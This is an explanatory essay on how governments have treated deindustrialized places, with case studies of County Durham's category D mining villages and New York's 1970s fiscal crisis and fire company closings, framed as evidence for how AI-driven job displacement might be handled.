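# How governments have treated places and people that lost economic value, and what this predicts for AI displacement

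## How a city loses its tax base and who then decides

Cities and whole regions sometimes lose the industry that funded them. A mine closes, a port loses its ships to a deeper harbour, or a car maker moves its plants, and the jobs do not come back. This lasting loss of factory, mine or port jobs is called deindustrialization. Most of the people stay, at least at first, and so do the schools, the water pipes and the city's debts, but the local government has less money for all of them. Someone must then decide who governs the place, which services stop and who pays for those who remain. Since the Second World War, governments in Britain, the United States, Japan, Germany and China have all faced these decisions. Some sent money for decades, while others appointed an administrator or planned for the place to empty. Their record is also evidence about how governments would treat people whose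 work advanced artificial intelligence (AI) had replaced.

The trouble starts in the tax base, meaning the property, incomes and sales in a place that its government can tax.

### Where a city's money comes from

Local governments get their money from taxes, grants from higher levels of government and, for things that last, loans. In *Going Granular* (2025), a comparison of municipal accounts in 37 countries of the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), grants and subsidies supplied 39.2% of municipal revenue on average and taxes 36.9%. Cities must repay loans out of later taxes and grants, so loans don't count as income. English councils, for instance, have separate budgets for building things and for running them, as the Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices* explains.

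The split of public revenue between central and local government varies widely between countries. Central government collected 91.8% of all public revenue in the United Kingdom in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenues and spending by level of government*, while local governments collected 35.2% in Korea and 31.4% in Sweden, against an average of 9.7%. Part of the difference reflects how much local governments do. Danish local governments do 64.3% of all public spending, and governments with that much responsibility usually collect more tax. Politics accounts for more of the difference. When cities depend on their own taxes, rich places have better services than poor ones, so a country that wants equal services has to collect money centrally and share it out.

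Joyce, Lowther and Whiteman (2026), in *How constrained is UK local government?*, ask whether low local taxes reflect a view that councils merely carry out tasks set by central government. Local taxes cover 18.3% of British councils' spending, compared with 1.9% in Estonia. These figures can overstate local power because, as the OECD notes in its work on tax autonomy, a tax works just like a grant when the national government controls its rate and base.

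American cities rely much more on their own revenue. Pagano and Hoene (2018) found that US municipalities raise about 75% of their revenue from their own taxes and fees, and that state aid, which had been about 22% since 1980, had fallen to 18% by 2012. Property tax is the largest revenue source for American local governments, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *50-State Property Tax Comparison Study* (2026). A Michigan town therefore loses tax revenue directly when its main plant closes, while the effect on an English town's budget depends largely on how much money ministers decide to send.

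### The arithmetic of a shrinking base

A hypothetical city has property worth $4 billion and taxes it at 2.5% a year, which raises $100 million. Of that, $40 million goes on debt, pensions and water pipes, none of which the city can cut. The other $60 million pays for services such as police, firefighters, parks and refuse collection. Then the main employer closes and the tax base falls by 40%, to $2.4 billion. At the same tax rate, the city now collects $60 million. The fixed bills still take $40 million, so the 40% fall in the tax base cuts spending on services by two thirds, to $20 million.

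In general, if *B* is the tax base, *t* the rate and *F* the fixed bills, the city has *tB − F* left for services, and a given percentage fall in the base cuts service spending by *tB / (tB − F)* times that percentage. With revenue of $100 million and fixed bills of $40 million, the multiplier is 100/60, or about 1.67. Old industrial cities tend to have a large *F*, because they laid their pipes and promised their pensions when they had more people. If the fixed bills were $60 million, a 40% fall in the tax base would leave nothing for services.

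If the city tries to keep its old budget, it must raise $100 million from $2.4 billion of property, which takes a rate of 4.17%. The effect on residents' bills depends on how the base fell. If 40% of the taxable property is gone (the plant, the shops that depended on it, the empty houses), every remaining owner's bill goes up by two thirds. If every property has lost 40% of its price, the average bill does not change. The owner of a house that fell from $100,000 to $60,000 still pays $2,500. But that owner may have lost a job, and the town across the boundary still charges 2.5%, so firms and families have a reason to choose the town instead. If another 10% of the base goes, a rate of 4.17% raises only $90 million from the remaining $2.16 billion, and the city must go to 4.63% to get its $100 million back. This is the downward fiscal spiral, in which a smaller base brings higher rates or worse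 services, and both shrink the base again.

Economists picture the limit on a city's taxes as a revenue hill. As the city raises its tax rate, revenue climbs, flattens and finally falls because taxpayers leave. Andrew Haughwout, Robert Inman and two colleagues estimated the hill for four American cities in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They found that Houston, New York and Philadelphia were near the top and only Minneapolis had much room to raise more revenue, according to the NBER's *Local Revenue Hills*. Philadelphia lost an estimated 173,000 jobs between 1971 and 2001 because it raised its wage tax, though the estimate depends on separating the tax's effect from the general decline of American industry. Inman had warned the city in 1992, "You cannot get out of this mess by simply raising taxes," according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Cities ignore the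 relationship between tax rates and tax revenues*.

Households seem to respond less sharply, so a city can lose money much faster than it loses people. Giesecke and Mateen, using detailed data on properties and where people live, found that a 10% rise in the property tax bill makes households about 1.5% more likely to move. If the same relationship held for a bill two thirds higher, which is further than the data can really support, households would be about a tenth more likely to move. A city that normally loses six in every hundred households a year would then lose between six and seven.

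The residents who stay also need more from the city. In *The Social and Fiscal Consequences of Urban Decline*, Manville and Kuhlmann (2018) studied 110 large American cities from 1980 to 2010. They describe fiscal stress as having two parts, a shrinking capacity to raise money and the poverty and crime that push spending up. The invented city's $20 million has to serve a poorer population than its $60 million did.

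Grants make a city's budget depend less on its tax base, as long as they aren't cut. If the same city had drawn half its $100 million from a national government and half from its own property tax, the fall would have cost it $20 million, and services would have dropped by a third, to $40 million. If the national government had then cut its grant by 40% too, services would have fallen to $20 million, as in the original case.

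### What a higher government can do

When a city can no longer cover its costs, its state or national government has roughly six options. They affect different parts of the city's finances and leave different people in charge.

| Course | Who decides afterwards | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The elected local government, within any conditions | Adds revenue |
| Control board | The elected government, but an appointed body must approve its budget and contracts | Forces spending down to revenue |
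| Emergency manager | One state appointee with the powers of mayor and council | Cuts spending, rewrites contracts, sells assets |
| Appointed commissioners | Appointees of the national government, who take over some or all of a council's functions | Spending, management and asset sales |
| Court bankruptcy | A judge, the city and its creditors | Reduces debts and sometimes pensions |
| Leaving the place alone | The elected local government | Nothing directly; the spiral runs its course |

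Control boards, emergency managers and commissioners are forms of outside takeover, in which a higher government suspends or overrules an elected local one, usually for financial reasons. American states adopted them gradually. Spiotto, in *The Role of the State in Supervising and Assisting Municipalities*, traces how states moved from simple limits on city debt to receivers, financial managers and special authorities that refinance a city's loans.

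Many states still prefer to stay out. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The State Role in Local Government Financial Distress* (2013) counted only 20 states with programmes to intervene. In the summer of 2012 three Californian cities moved to file for bankruptcy protection within two weeks of each other, and the state offered no help. Rhode Island, by contrast, intervened when the small city of Central Falls went bankrupt in 2011. A state-appointed receiver reduced spending, raised taxes, sharply cut retirement benefits and paid the bondholders, and the city left bankruptcy after only 13 months. Rhode Island had created a new protection for investors in the city's bonds, so taxpayers and pensioners bore much of the cost.

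English councils cannot go bankrupt. When a council expects to spend more than its income, its finance officer issues a section 114 notice, which stops new spending without that officer's permission. Ministers may then intervene if they are satisfied that the council is failing its "best value" duty, the legal test that a minister restated in Parallel Parliament's *Local Government* (2026). In March 2026, Nottingham, Croydon, Warrington and Woking were all under commissioners or ministerial envoys, who are a lighter form of intervention, according to the UK Parliament's *Local Government Best Value* (2026). The government also promised to repay £500 million of Woking's debt.

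More often ministers let a council sell assets or borrow to cover its running costs. Exceptional support usually takes this form, and the Institute for Government found that ministers granted £1.4 billion of it to 18 councils in 2024–25. Borrowing fills this year's gap but adds to the council's fixed bills in later years.

There is little evidence that takeover restores a city's finances. The LSE's *State appointed managers are no better than local officials* (2023) describes research that reached the conclusion in its title. Pew found no relationship across the states between having an intervention programme and having healthy local finances, though this is a coarse test because states mostly act after the crisis has arrived. An appointee can cut services more freely than a mayor who faces voters, but cannot bring back $1.6 billion of lost property.

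### When the higher government causes the distress

The governments that send in managers also write the rules for how cities raise money. *Beyond State Takeovers*, a Michigan State University study (Sapotichne, Rosebrook and colleagues, 2015), examined why financial emergencies after the 2007–09 recession had clustered in a few states. It concluded that some states "incubate" distress by capping what cities may raise, sending them little aid and imposing heavy costs on them, all at once.

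The team scored the 48 contiguous states on how much they constrain local revenue and how much they push up local spending. The revenue score was the severity of a state's limits on local taxes minus its aid per resident. The spending score was the share of public employees with union coverage, a stand-in for the labour costs that state bargaining laws raise. Most states that score high on one scale score lower on the other. New York and Connecticut have high labour costs but sent their local governments around $1,000 per resident a year. Texas and Georgia sent about $40, but their cities face less pressure from labour costs. Michigan, California, Oregon and Washington scored high on both scales.

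Two amendments to Michigan's constitution did much to limit what its cities could collect. The Headlee Amendment of 1978 requires property tax rates to fall when values rise faster than inflation. Proposal A of 1994 capped the growth of each property's taxable value and barred cities from raising their rates again afterwards. Neither amendment stops the tax base from falling, but a cap on taxable values slows its recovery. If the invented city's property market recovers completely over ten years, from $2.4 billion to $4 billion, but taxable values may grow only with inflation, at 2% a year, the tax base reaches $2.93 billion. The city then collects $73 million where it once collected $100 million. If the state also caps rates, the 4.17% rate that would have saved the old budget may be illegal from the start. Michigan is one of thirteen states that cap rates, revenue growth and assessment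 growth, according to *Township Tax Shelters*.

State aid shrank over the same years. Michigan shares part of its sales tax with local governments. The constitution guarantees some of this money, and legislators may set the rest each year, as Gielczyk (2025) explains in *Budget Briefing*, a history from the state legislature's fiscal agency. Between 2004–05 and 2009–10, cuts and new formulas ended the discretionary payments for almost 1,300 cities, villages and townships. In 2011–12 the state cut the remaining discretionary payments by a third, to $209.7 million. The Michigan Municipal League, which lobbies for cities, reports in *Michigan Investment in Municipalities Worst in Nation* (2016) that the state "diverted" more than $7.5 billion between 2002 and 2015. That word assumes the money belonged to the cities, but Gielczyk confirms that the state routinely paid well below the formula in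 its own law.

The Michigan State study relies on union coverage, a rough measure of what a state forces its cities to spend. Oregon and Washington have had far fewer emergencies than Michigan, though the study puts them in the same group. State rules probably do the most harm where an industry has already collapsed. The study may also understate the pressure on city budgets, because its aid figures stop in 2005, before Michigan's deepest cuts. It does not deny that some cities were badly run. It criticizes Michigan's emergency manager law for treating bad management as the whole problem, since the law gives the manager sweeping power over spending and very little over revenue.

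Grant cuts had a similar effect in England. Core funding per person fell by 26% between 2010–11 and 2024–25 for councils in the most deprived tenth of areas and by 11% in the least deprived, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *How have English councils' funding and spending changed?* (2024). Councils could not easily replace the money by raising council tax, the main local tax on homes, because increases above a set limit (5% in 2023–24 for councils that provide social care) need a local referendum. The Institute for Government attributes every section 114 notice partly to mismanagement, but stresses that councils turned to risky borrowing and property investment in response to the cuts.

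The government has since reversed direction. From 2026–27 it will estimate how much each council needs and how much it could raise at an average tax rate, and use grants to fill the difference. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Government confirms big redistribution of funding* (2025), this should raise core funding by 15.4% in real terms by 2028–29 for the most deprived tenth of councils and by 0.8% for the least deprived tenth.

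### Why AI raises the question now

When a mining town failed, the national government could still tax the rest of the country. AI might shrink the national tax base as well as the local one. According to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, taxes on labour bring in about two thirds of US federal revenue, and AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with highly paid workers hit hardest. In the worst of five scenarios in the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), to which the office gives a 5% chance, the cumulative shortfall in the city's tax revenue reaches $14 billion by 2030. Early evidence points the other way. *Artificial intelligence and local debt* (2026) cites work by Andreadis and colleagues showing that US counties with more AI job postings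 gained educated workers, higher property values and cheaper borrowing. But these are places where firms are hiring for AI, so the findings show little about places where firms use AI instead of hiring. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments lose their incentive to invest in people once AI, not human labour, produces the wealth, a problem they call the intelligence curse.

Nine cases, from the mining villages of County Durham to the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, show what governments have done so far. Five questions make them comparable:

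1. Who decided: elected councillors, a minister, a judge or an appointee, and to whom did they answer?
2. What did they cut first? The arithmetic forces a cut, but someone still chooses between a fire station and a bond payment. Some governments chose service withdrawal, a decision to stop or reduce public services in some places in order to save money or keep them elsewhere.
3. What money came from outside? This includes transfers, the pensions, benefits and grants that a wider government pays to people or places.
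4. Could people vote, protest or leave, and did it change anything when they did?
5. What happened afterwards, both to the place and to the people who had lived there?

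## County Durham: mining villages marked for no further investment

Many villages in County Durham, in north-east England, grew up only because a coal pit opened beside them. After the Second World War the older pits, mostly in the west of the county, were running out of coal. In 1951 the county council published a list of places where public investment should stop, years before some of their pits closed. The council was elected, and the Labour Party, which most miners voted for, had controlled it for decades. It was not bankrupt, and no minister had sent in commissioners.

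### The plan of 1951

*Condemned to die* (Snowdon, 1979) is an account by the public health official who condemned unfit houses around Bishop Auckland, a market town in the south-west of the county. Unemployment there had reached 60% in 1932, and owners had stopped repairing their property. In 1949 two planners working for the national government, George Pepler and P. W. MacFarlane, proposed gathering the people of the worst villages into larger centres, where new factories would need workers. They wanted Witton Park, a former ironworking village of about 2,500 people, "wholly depopulated and returned to agriculture". They insisted that they had considered only the well-being of the inhabitants. The writer Ada Temple had argued in 1940 that the best people had already left, and that only removing the hamlets would stop the rest from inbreeding. She later told Snowdon that county planning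 officers had quoted her work at length in support of their plan.

The county's planners put every settlement into one of four categories based on the jobs likely to remain nearby, the condition of its buildings and its site.

| Category | What the planners expected | What the council would invest |
|---|---|---|
| A | Growth, or people moving in from elsewhere | Considerable further capital |
| B | A steady population | Enough for the present population |
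| C | Some people leaving | Enough for a smaller population |
| D | A considerable loss of people | No further capital on any considerable scale |

When houses in a category D village became uninhabitable, their replacements would be built elsewhere. The planners would match spending on services to the remaining life of the other houses. They also wrote that "there is no proposal to demolish any village". They gave four reasons for a D rating: too little work, a bad site, poor houses and a lack of social facilities. Their broader aim was a county with fewer, larger settlements, which would provide "compact labour pools" for new industry and better facilities for residents. The government had already designated one such settlement in 1948, the new town of Peterlee in the east of the county.

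The reasoning has some force, because a school or a sewer costs nearly as much for 300 people as for 600, and a budget spread over more than a hundred dwindling villages might have given none of them a good one. Arthur Skeffington, a junior housing minister, made much the same case in a debate in Hansard (1969), the official record of Parliament. He argued that a few larger centres could have modern facilities, which would stop people drifting away. A New York official later called a similar idea planned shrinkage. In a written answer in Hansard (1972), a minister told MPs that no English county council besides Durham's had adopted similar principles in its development plan.

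### How a village ran down

The county council decided whether anyone could build in a village but had no power to demolish one. The smaller district councils condemned and cleared unfit houses and built council homes. In a category D village, the district cleared a street, the county refused permission to rebuild it, and the tenants moved to an estate elsewhere. The population then fell, as the planners had forecast, and Snowdon calls the forecast self-fulfilling.

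Much depended on which houses an official judged unfit. In an interview for Blackman's *Housing policy and community action in County Durham and County Armagh* (1987), Snowdon admitted that he had condemned some on what now looked like "very shaky grounds", and that the government's inspector had always approved. Clearance was also slow and piecemeal. *New Plans, Old Methods* (2025), a local-history blog post, cites a 1969 television documentary on Witton Park, where people waiting for a council house lived among half-demolished houses. Not every public body followed the plan. In the late 1950s Witton Park got a public lavatory, new footpaths and, in some streets, its first electricity, but those streets were demolished within ten years.

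Counts of the category D villages differ. Snowdon gives 114 at the start, while Pattison's 2004 article in *Planning Perspectives*, based on newspapers of the time, gives 121. The listing for Ontelly's documentary *Planning for Destruction* gives a figure of almost 100,000 people affected, without a source.

By 1979, according to *New Plans, Old Methods*, only three villages had disappeared completely. The post does not name them, and no other source confirms the count. If the count is right, between 111 and 118 villages survived, some barely. Waterhouses lost almost two thirds of its houses. Stanley Crook lost three streets but still had 405 people in 2001. Bishop Auckland's council alone demolished nearly 2,300 houses before it changed course in the late 1960s, though some were slums in the town itself and in other category A places.

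### Hamsteels and Witton Park

Hamsteels was a colliery village in the west of the county. One resident told an interviewer in the early 1960s that the household had spent more than £400 on its home, not knowing that the house was due for demolition. Newspaper headlines collected by Pattison show residents preparing to fight a "death blow" in 1963, pleading for the council's cooperation in 1965 and talking of going to court in 1967. Their campaign failed. The last 17 people left in 1973, and bulldozers flattened the village. Opencast mining then began on the site, where the remaining coal could be dug from the surface without a village of miners.

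Some villages disappeared with less resistance. Middle Rainton, on the road from Durham to Sunderland, had 842 people in 1851. Its nearest pit closed in 1896, and slum clearance had removed much of the village before the county plan existed. By the 1950s only 113 people remained. The council moved them out a few houses at a time, some to nearby estates and some to Peterlee, and the last house was demolished in 1964. In a case like this, the plan probably only sped up a decline that was already under way.

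Witton Park lost its ironworks in 1882 but was still a busy place in 1949, with 603 houses, six pubs and a cinema. Snowdon used his own department's inspection sheets, which covered 420 occupied houses, to test planners' view that such villages were elderly and listless. About 70% of the households were families with children, and about half of the tenants had lived in the same house for more than ten years. In 1954 a residents' committee, led by the vicar and a Labour councillor, asked the village's adults whether they wanted new houses there or elsewhere, and more than 95% wanted them in Witton Park.

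The committee took its case to a public inquiry in 1956. The minister spared the neighbouring village of Escomb but confirmed Witton Park's category D status. By 1979 Witton Park had 213 houses and fewer than 500 people. It still had three working churches, two pubs and a carnival, which villagers had revived in 1976. Many former residents came back for its social events.

### Labour councillors and Labour voters

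Labour held 25 of the 32 seats on Bishop Auckland's district council in 1952, and miners were the largest group of councillors in those years. The council accepted the county plan with little argument. Snowdon, who was at the meetings, recalls that few members had the chance to read it. Officers gave them a summary, which repeated the assurance that nobody proposed to demolish any village. The Labour leader of the time told him in the late 1970s that not even county councillors had known the plan would mean no building in the villages. The leader had reason to remember it that way, but the district council did act as if it had not understood the plan. In 1954 it voted to build 250 houses in Witton Park, and the county refused. When Conservative members then moved to withdraw the council's support for the plan, they lost by sixteen votes to three.

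Party discipline helped keep the policy in place. One Labour member who sat on both the district and county councils said openly that he opposed category D in Bishop Auckland but had to vote for it at County Hall, because the Labour group there had decided the matter. The district group allowed its members to support rebuilding in the villages. This did the party no harm, since the county would turn the schemes down.

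Voters punished Labour, but this did not protect the villages. Over nine years the party lost nine councillors in the five main category D settlements around Bishop Auckland, some to former Labour members who stood as independents. In 1964 it lost the district council, which it had controlled for 27 years. But the district had no power to change the plan, and Labour kept control of the county. People in category D villages were a minority of the county's voters, and most of the others lived in places that the plan left alone or promised to improve. Clearance also moved opponents out, so the villages had fewer votes each year.

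### How the policy ended

The protests became more organized in the 1960s. Residents around Eldon Lane formed an association in 1962, and in 1967 independent councillors from several villages founded a county-wide campaign, the County Redevelopment of Villages Action Committee. Some of its members set up a housing association that bought and renovated condemned colliery houses. In its 1964 review of the plan, the county replaced the letters A to D, partly because D had come to stand for words like doom and death, but kept the policy.

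For several years, the county and the national government each defended the policy when the other was willing to relax it. In 1968 the minister agreed that the county should reconsider Witton Park, which had pleasant surroundings and lay close to Bishop Auckland. The county replied in 1970 that it saw no logical reason to do so. At Hamsterley Colliery, in the north-west of the county, the local council wanted to replace 50 worn-out prefabricated bungalows with permanent houses, and by then the county supported the plan. All the evidence at the public inquiry was favourable, but the inspector recommended refusal in "the best interests of the county as a whole", as Skeffington told the Commons in Hansard, and the minister agreed. The county had made the policy freely but could not drop it on its own. When it asked to reclassify a dozen villages in 1971, MPs complained in Hansard (1972) that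 the wait for an answer was harming the villages.

The decisive change came from the districts. A reorganization in 1974 merged Bishop Auckland into a larger council, Wear Valley, which hired its own planning officer. Labour had regained control there with younger members, after 20 years of protest. In December 1976 Wear Valley declared its "total opposition" to category D. The county's other district councils demanded more freedom over their villages in October 1977, and on 10 November a county committee voted to put every village in category A or B. Two years later the government abolished the remaining categories.

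The campaigns deserve much of the credit, but changes in national funding and the plan's own failure also helped. Blackman notes that from the late 1960s national governments moved money from clearance to the repair of old houses, so councils had less money for demolition. Wear Valley's Labour leader told him that the growth centres had not attracted the industry the planners expected. Witton Park's residents had been making their case since 1954, but they won only when the plan no longer suited the councils either.

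The reprieve brought little new building. Private firms had said they would build in the villages as soon as the restrictions ended, but in the recession that followed they preferred the larger towns. The argument over demolition continues. In September 2025 the campaign group SAVE Britain's Heritage set out to stop the clearance of 110 homes in Horden, a former pit village on the coast. The county no longer has a list of places to run down, so *New Plans, Old Methods* goes too far in treating the clearance as the old policy under another name.

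### Did people get better houses?

The best defence of the plan is that most families ended up in better houses, which is probably true if we consider only the buildings. Blackman quotes a retired miner who remembered back-to-back rows in the 1920s with an open sewer beside them and diphtheria among the children. Pre-war inspectors in part of Witton Park found damp, dark houses without a proper water supply. Even *New Plans, Old Methods*, which is hostile to the policy, accepts that the new council housing would often have been an improvement.

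The new housing cost more to live in, however. Just over half of the Witton Park tenants in Snowdon's records had paid the equivalent of 50p a week or less. A local trade union official quoted by Blackman said that families who moved from Stanley Crook to neighbouring Billy Row had expensive central heating in their new homes, and some got bills of £70 to £100 a quarter. Their old houses had open fires, so when money was short they could burn wood they had gathered or coal from the slag heap.

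Some of the new estates were bad places to live. At Bessemer Park, an estate of about 1,000 homes dating from 1971 in the growth centre of Spennymoor, the deck-access flats were soon damp and hard to heat. By 1977 the housing department traced about three quarters of its problem tenancies, such as those in arrears or facing eviction, to the estate. New jobs also disappeared. Courtaulds, a textile company, had opened a spinning mill in Spennymoor with public help and promised "a job for life", but it closed the mill in 1979, after ten years, when 1,500 people worked there.

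The defence also assumes that families had to leave to get a decent home. Grants for improving old houses had existed since 1949, but Bishop Auckland made little use of them until 1971. The council and its successor then helped to improve more than 3,000 houses. Blackman argues that by then clearance had removed the worst of the colliery rows, and most of the remaining houses could be repaired. The plan therefore did much more for families who moved early from houses beyond repair than for those who lost sound houses in the 1960s. Binchester, where Pepler and MacFarlane had seen no point in rebuilding, kept its houses because the campaigners' housing association bought and renovated about 120 of them. At Escomb, where residents persuaded the council to improve their houses, prices rose from between £1,000 and £2,000 to £20,000, partly because of inflation.

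## New York: the control board and the closing of fire companies

New York City also withdrew services from places that were losing people, but unlike County Durham, it never published a list of them. Between 1972 and 1976 it closed or moved dozens of fire companies, many of them in poor neighbourhoods where fires were becoming more common, and large parts of the Bronx burned. During those years the city became unable to borrow, and the state put a control board over its elected government. Writers still disagree about whether officials meant to empty those neighbourhoods.

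### How the city ran out of credit

At the end of the Second World War, 28% of New York's workers had manufacturing jobs, mostly in small factories. Many of the factories later moved to the suburbs, the South or abroad, and shipping companies moved to a deeper harbour in New Jersey. The city lost half a million jobs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Middle-income families were leaving too, because federal tax breaks and new highways made the suburbs attractive and many white families did not want Black or Latino neighbours. The number of New Yorkers on public assistance rose from about 323,000 in 1960 to 1.26 million in 1972.

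New York's government provided far more services than most city governments, including its own hospitals and a university that charged no tuition. Its yearly spending grew from about $2.5 billion in the early 1960s to more than $10 billion a decade later. With the banks' encouragement, the city borrowed to cover the gap between its spending and its revenue, until the banks stopped selling its debt in the spring of 1975.

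The state then set up the Municipal Assistance Corporation to borrow on the city's behalf. Investors were still nervous. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, the corporation at first sold only $2 billion of a planned $3 billion in bonds, and it had to pay 11% interest when good municipal bonds paid 6.89%. The corporation insisted that the city freeze wages, lay off workers, raise subway fares and charge students tuition.

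In October 1975 President Gerald Ford promised to veto any federal rescue of the city and criticized its public hospitals and free university as extravagances. He changed his mind within weeks. The federal government lent the city up to $2.3 billion a year, repayable within the same year, and from 1978 it guaranteed some of the city's longer-term debt. City workers' pension funds also bought the bonds. Nearly all of this new help was credit, which the city had to repay by spending less on services.

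### What the board controlled

In September 1975 the state legislature created the Emergency Financial Control Board. The governor chaired it and appointed three members from the private sector. Together these four could outvote the other three members, who were the mayor and the state and city comptrollers (elected financial officers). According to the Manhattan Institute, the state justified overriding elected city officials by declaring the city's finances a "disaster and an emergency". The journalist Ken Auletta called the arrangement "fiscal martial law", in a phrase quoted by Gotham Gazette.

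A later text of the law, Justia's *New York State Financial Emergency Act for the City of New York* (2016), requires the city to write a financial plan covering several years. The board can approve, reject or change the plan, including its revenue forecasts. During a control period the city cannot borrow without the board's approval, and the board can block contracts that do not fit the plan. Officials who knowingly disobey an order risk suspension, dismissal and a criminal conviction. The plan must provide for paying bondholders in full. The board could force the mayor to cut spending, but the city still chose how to spend the money within the total, including which firehouses to keep open.

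City workers faced the first cuts. The law froze their wages, and the city eliminated tens of thousands of jobs. The City University began charging tuition in 1976. Public hospitals closed, including Sydenham in Harlem, which protesters occupied in 1980 to try to keep it open. New Yorkers could still vote, and in 1977 they replaced Mayor Abraham Beame with Edward Koch, who continued the cuts. Under its current text, New York State Senate's *Administration of the board* (2025), the law remains in force until at least July 2035.

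### Roger Starr's proposal

In 1976 Roger Starr, who ran the city's housing agency, proposed what he called planned shrinkage. According to a *New York Times* article from that year, quoted at length in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), the city would hasten the decline of neighbourhoods that were already losing people, so that it could concentrate later cuts there and stop "thinning out" police, fire and subway services everywhere. Starr made the case in the *New York Times Magazine* that November. *Not So Fun City* (Casari, 2011) quotes his suggestion that New York accept a smaller population and cut services to match.

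The argument is partly about cost, as it was in Durham, and partly about fairness. If every neighbourhood loses a fifth of its police officers and clinics, better-off residents can hire guards, see private doctors or move. Poor residents cannot, so cutting services evenly hurts them most. On this view, they would be better off living in fewer neighbourhoods with adequate services.

That holds only if the people who leave have somewhere to go, and Starr's critics objected that his plan would simply drive them out. According to Wallace and Wallace, the Bronx south of Fordham Road still had about twice as many people as Buffalo after the fires. Starr opposed rebuilding there and preferred to leave the land empty until someone found a use for it, possibly industry. He had shown little concern for what moving does to people, writing in a 1960s book that American communities of similar class and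 income could be taken apart and put together again "about as readily as freight trains".

Protests from Black communities eventually forced Starr from office, and the city never adopted his proposal as an official plan. The proposal cannot have caused the first fire company closings, which came four years earlier. Wallace and Wallace reply that the city had been practising planned shrinkage long before Starr named it. Their claim depends on how and why the city chose which fire companies to close.

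### The formula behind the closings

Fire alarms in New York nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while firefighting resources hardly changed (Green and Kolesar 2004, *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*). A company is the crew of one engine or ladder truck, and some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. In 1968 the firefighters' unions won 16 new companies for the busiest neighbourhoods. The same year Mayor John Lindsay brought in RAND, which until then had worked mostly for the military, to form the New York City-RAND Institute, where Kolesar was a researcher.

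The team judged fire protection mainly by how quickly a company could arrive. Its central tool was a square-root law. If a region has area *A* and, on average, *N* companies free to answer a call, the average distance they travel is about

*k* × √(*A* / *N*)

where *k* is a constant. Each free company covers an area of *A/N*, and the distance across an area grows with its square root. Dividing by the speed of a fire engine gives a travel time.

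By this measure, closing a company does the least harm in the regions with the most companies. Suppose two regions each cover 16 square miles, and one has 16 available companies while the other has four. Closing one company lengthens the average trip by about 3% in the first region and about 15% in the second.

The researchers sorted the city's neighbourhoods into seven classes of hazard, such as dense housing with a high fire risk or small wooden houses, and compared response times within each class. A region that had faster responses than the average for its class could lose a company. For the later closings they added a second model to identify the company whose removal would lengthen trips the least.

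Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, explains that cities put extra companies where fires are common, so those neighbourhoods have both short response times and heavy losses. When money runs short and cities use response times to choose which companies to close, they close the ones they added because of the fires. Thomson found the same pattern decades later. Of 26 companies that New York closed in 2003 or planned to close in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

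The RAND team knew that response time was a proxy for lives and property lost. In a 1975 article that Thomson quotes, they presumed that faster arrival would reduce losses "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Wallace and Wallace report that team member Edward Ignall had asked in an internal memo how much a minute of response time was worth. The closings went ahead without an answer.

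Wallace and Wallace make several other criticisms:

- The model's clock stopped when the engine reached the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longest in crowded tenements.
- The model used averages, though alarms came in bursts and several nearby companies might be out at once.
- It assumed that the department sent two engines and two ladder trucks to each alarm, when it normally sent three engines and two ladder trucks.
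- The researchers timed only 15 vehicles, none of them an engine, and 11 of the 15 worked in Lower Manhattan.

Green and Kolesar answer that later tests in other cities confirmed the travel-time formula. This addresses the thin data but does not show that travel time was the right measure. They also describe how the firefighters' union defeated a plan to put more companies on duty in the evenings, when fires peaked.

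### Which companies closed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the RAND and fire department account, puts the savings at more than $5 million a year. The city closed more companies in 1974, 1975 and 1976, after the mayor's office asked for the closings directly.

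Counts of the closings differ. Green and Kolesar give 24 locations closed and ten companies permanently disbanded by 1978. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, counts about 50 units that the city disbanded or moved away from crowded, fire-prone areas between 1972 and 1976. Moving a company out of the Bronx also reduced fire protection there, so the larger count better reflects what residents lost. The city also cut crews by 20 to 25%, and the department shrank from 14,700 people in 1970 to 10,200 in 1976.

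The elected city government, under Lindsay and then Beame, ordered most of the closings before the 1975 crisis, so they were not the control board's decision. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost, partly because the city could point to RAND's analysis. Protest worked better in places with more political influence. In Northside, a white working-class part of Brooklyn, residents occupied the firehouse of Engine Company 212 for more than a year until the city restored it. According to Wallace and Wallace, the city reopened companies mainly in white or racially mixed middle-class areas.

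### Three explanations of the fires

The Bronx lost about 100,000 homes, roughly one in five, to abandonment and arson between 1970 and 1981, according to *The Burning of the Bronx*, a Metropolitics review of historian Bench Ansfield's book *Born in Flames* (2025). PhillyVoice reports that an estimated 250,000 people there lost their homes. Citywide, engine companies spent 63,000 hours at building fires in 1976, up from 44,000 in 1972.

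Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973, argue that the city abandoned these neighbourhoods deliberately. They point to a 1970 memo in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Richard Nixon, used RAND's figures to describe fires in Black neighbourhoods as a sign of "social pathology" and recommended a period of "benign neglect" on race. In its 1969 master plan, the city predicted that between two thirds and three quarters of the homes in one South Bronx district would empty within five years, and treated this as a chance to bring in industry. In 1970 the fire chief for the South Bronx reported that the companies added in 1968 would help handle the rise in fires he expected, but the city began removing companies in 1972.

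These documents show that officials expected the neighbourhoods to empty and that some officials wanted the land. None of the passages the Wallaces quote records a decision to let buildings burn. Alarms had also more than tripled between 1956 and 1969, before any fire companies closed.

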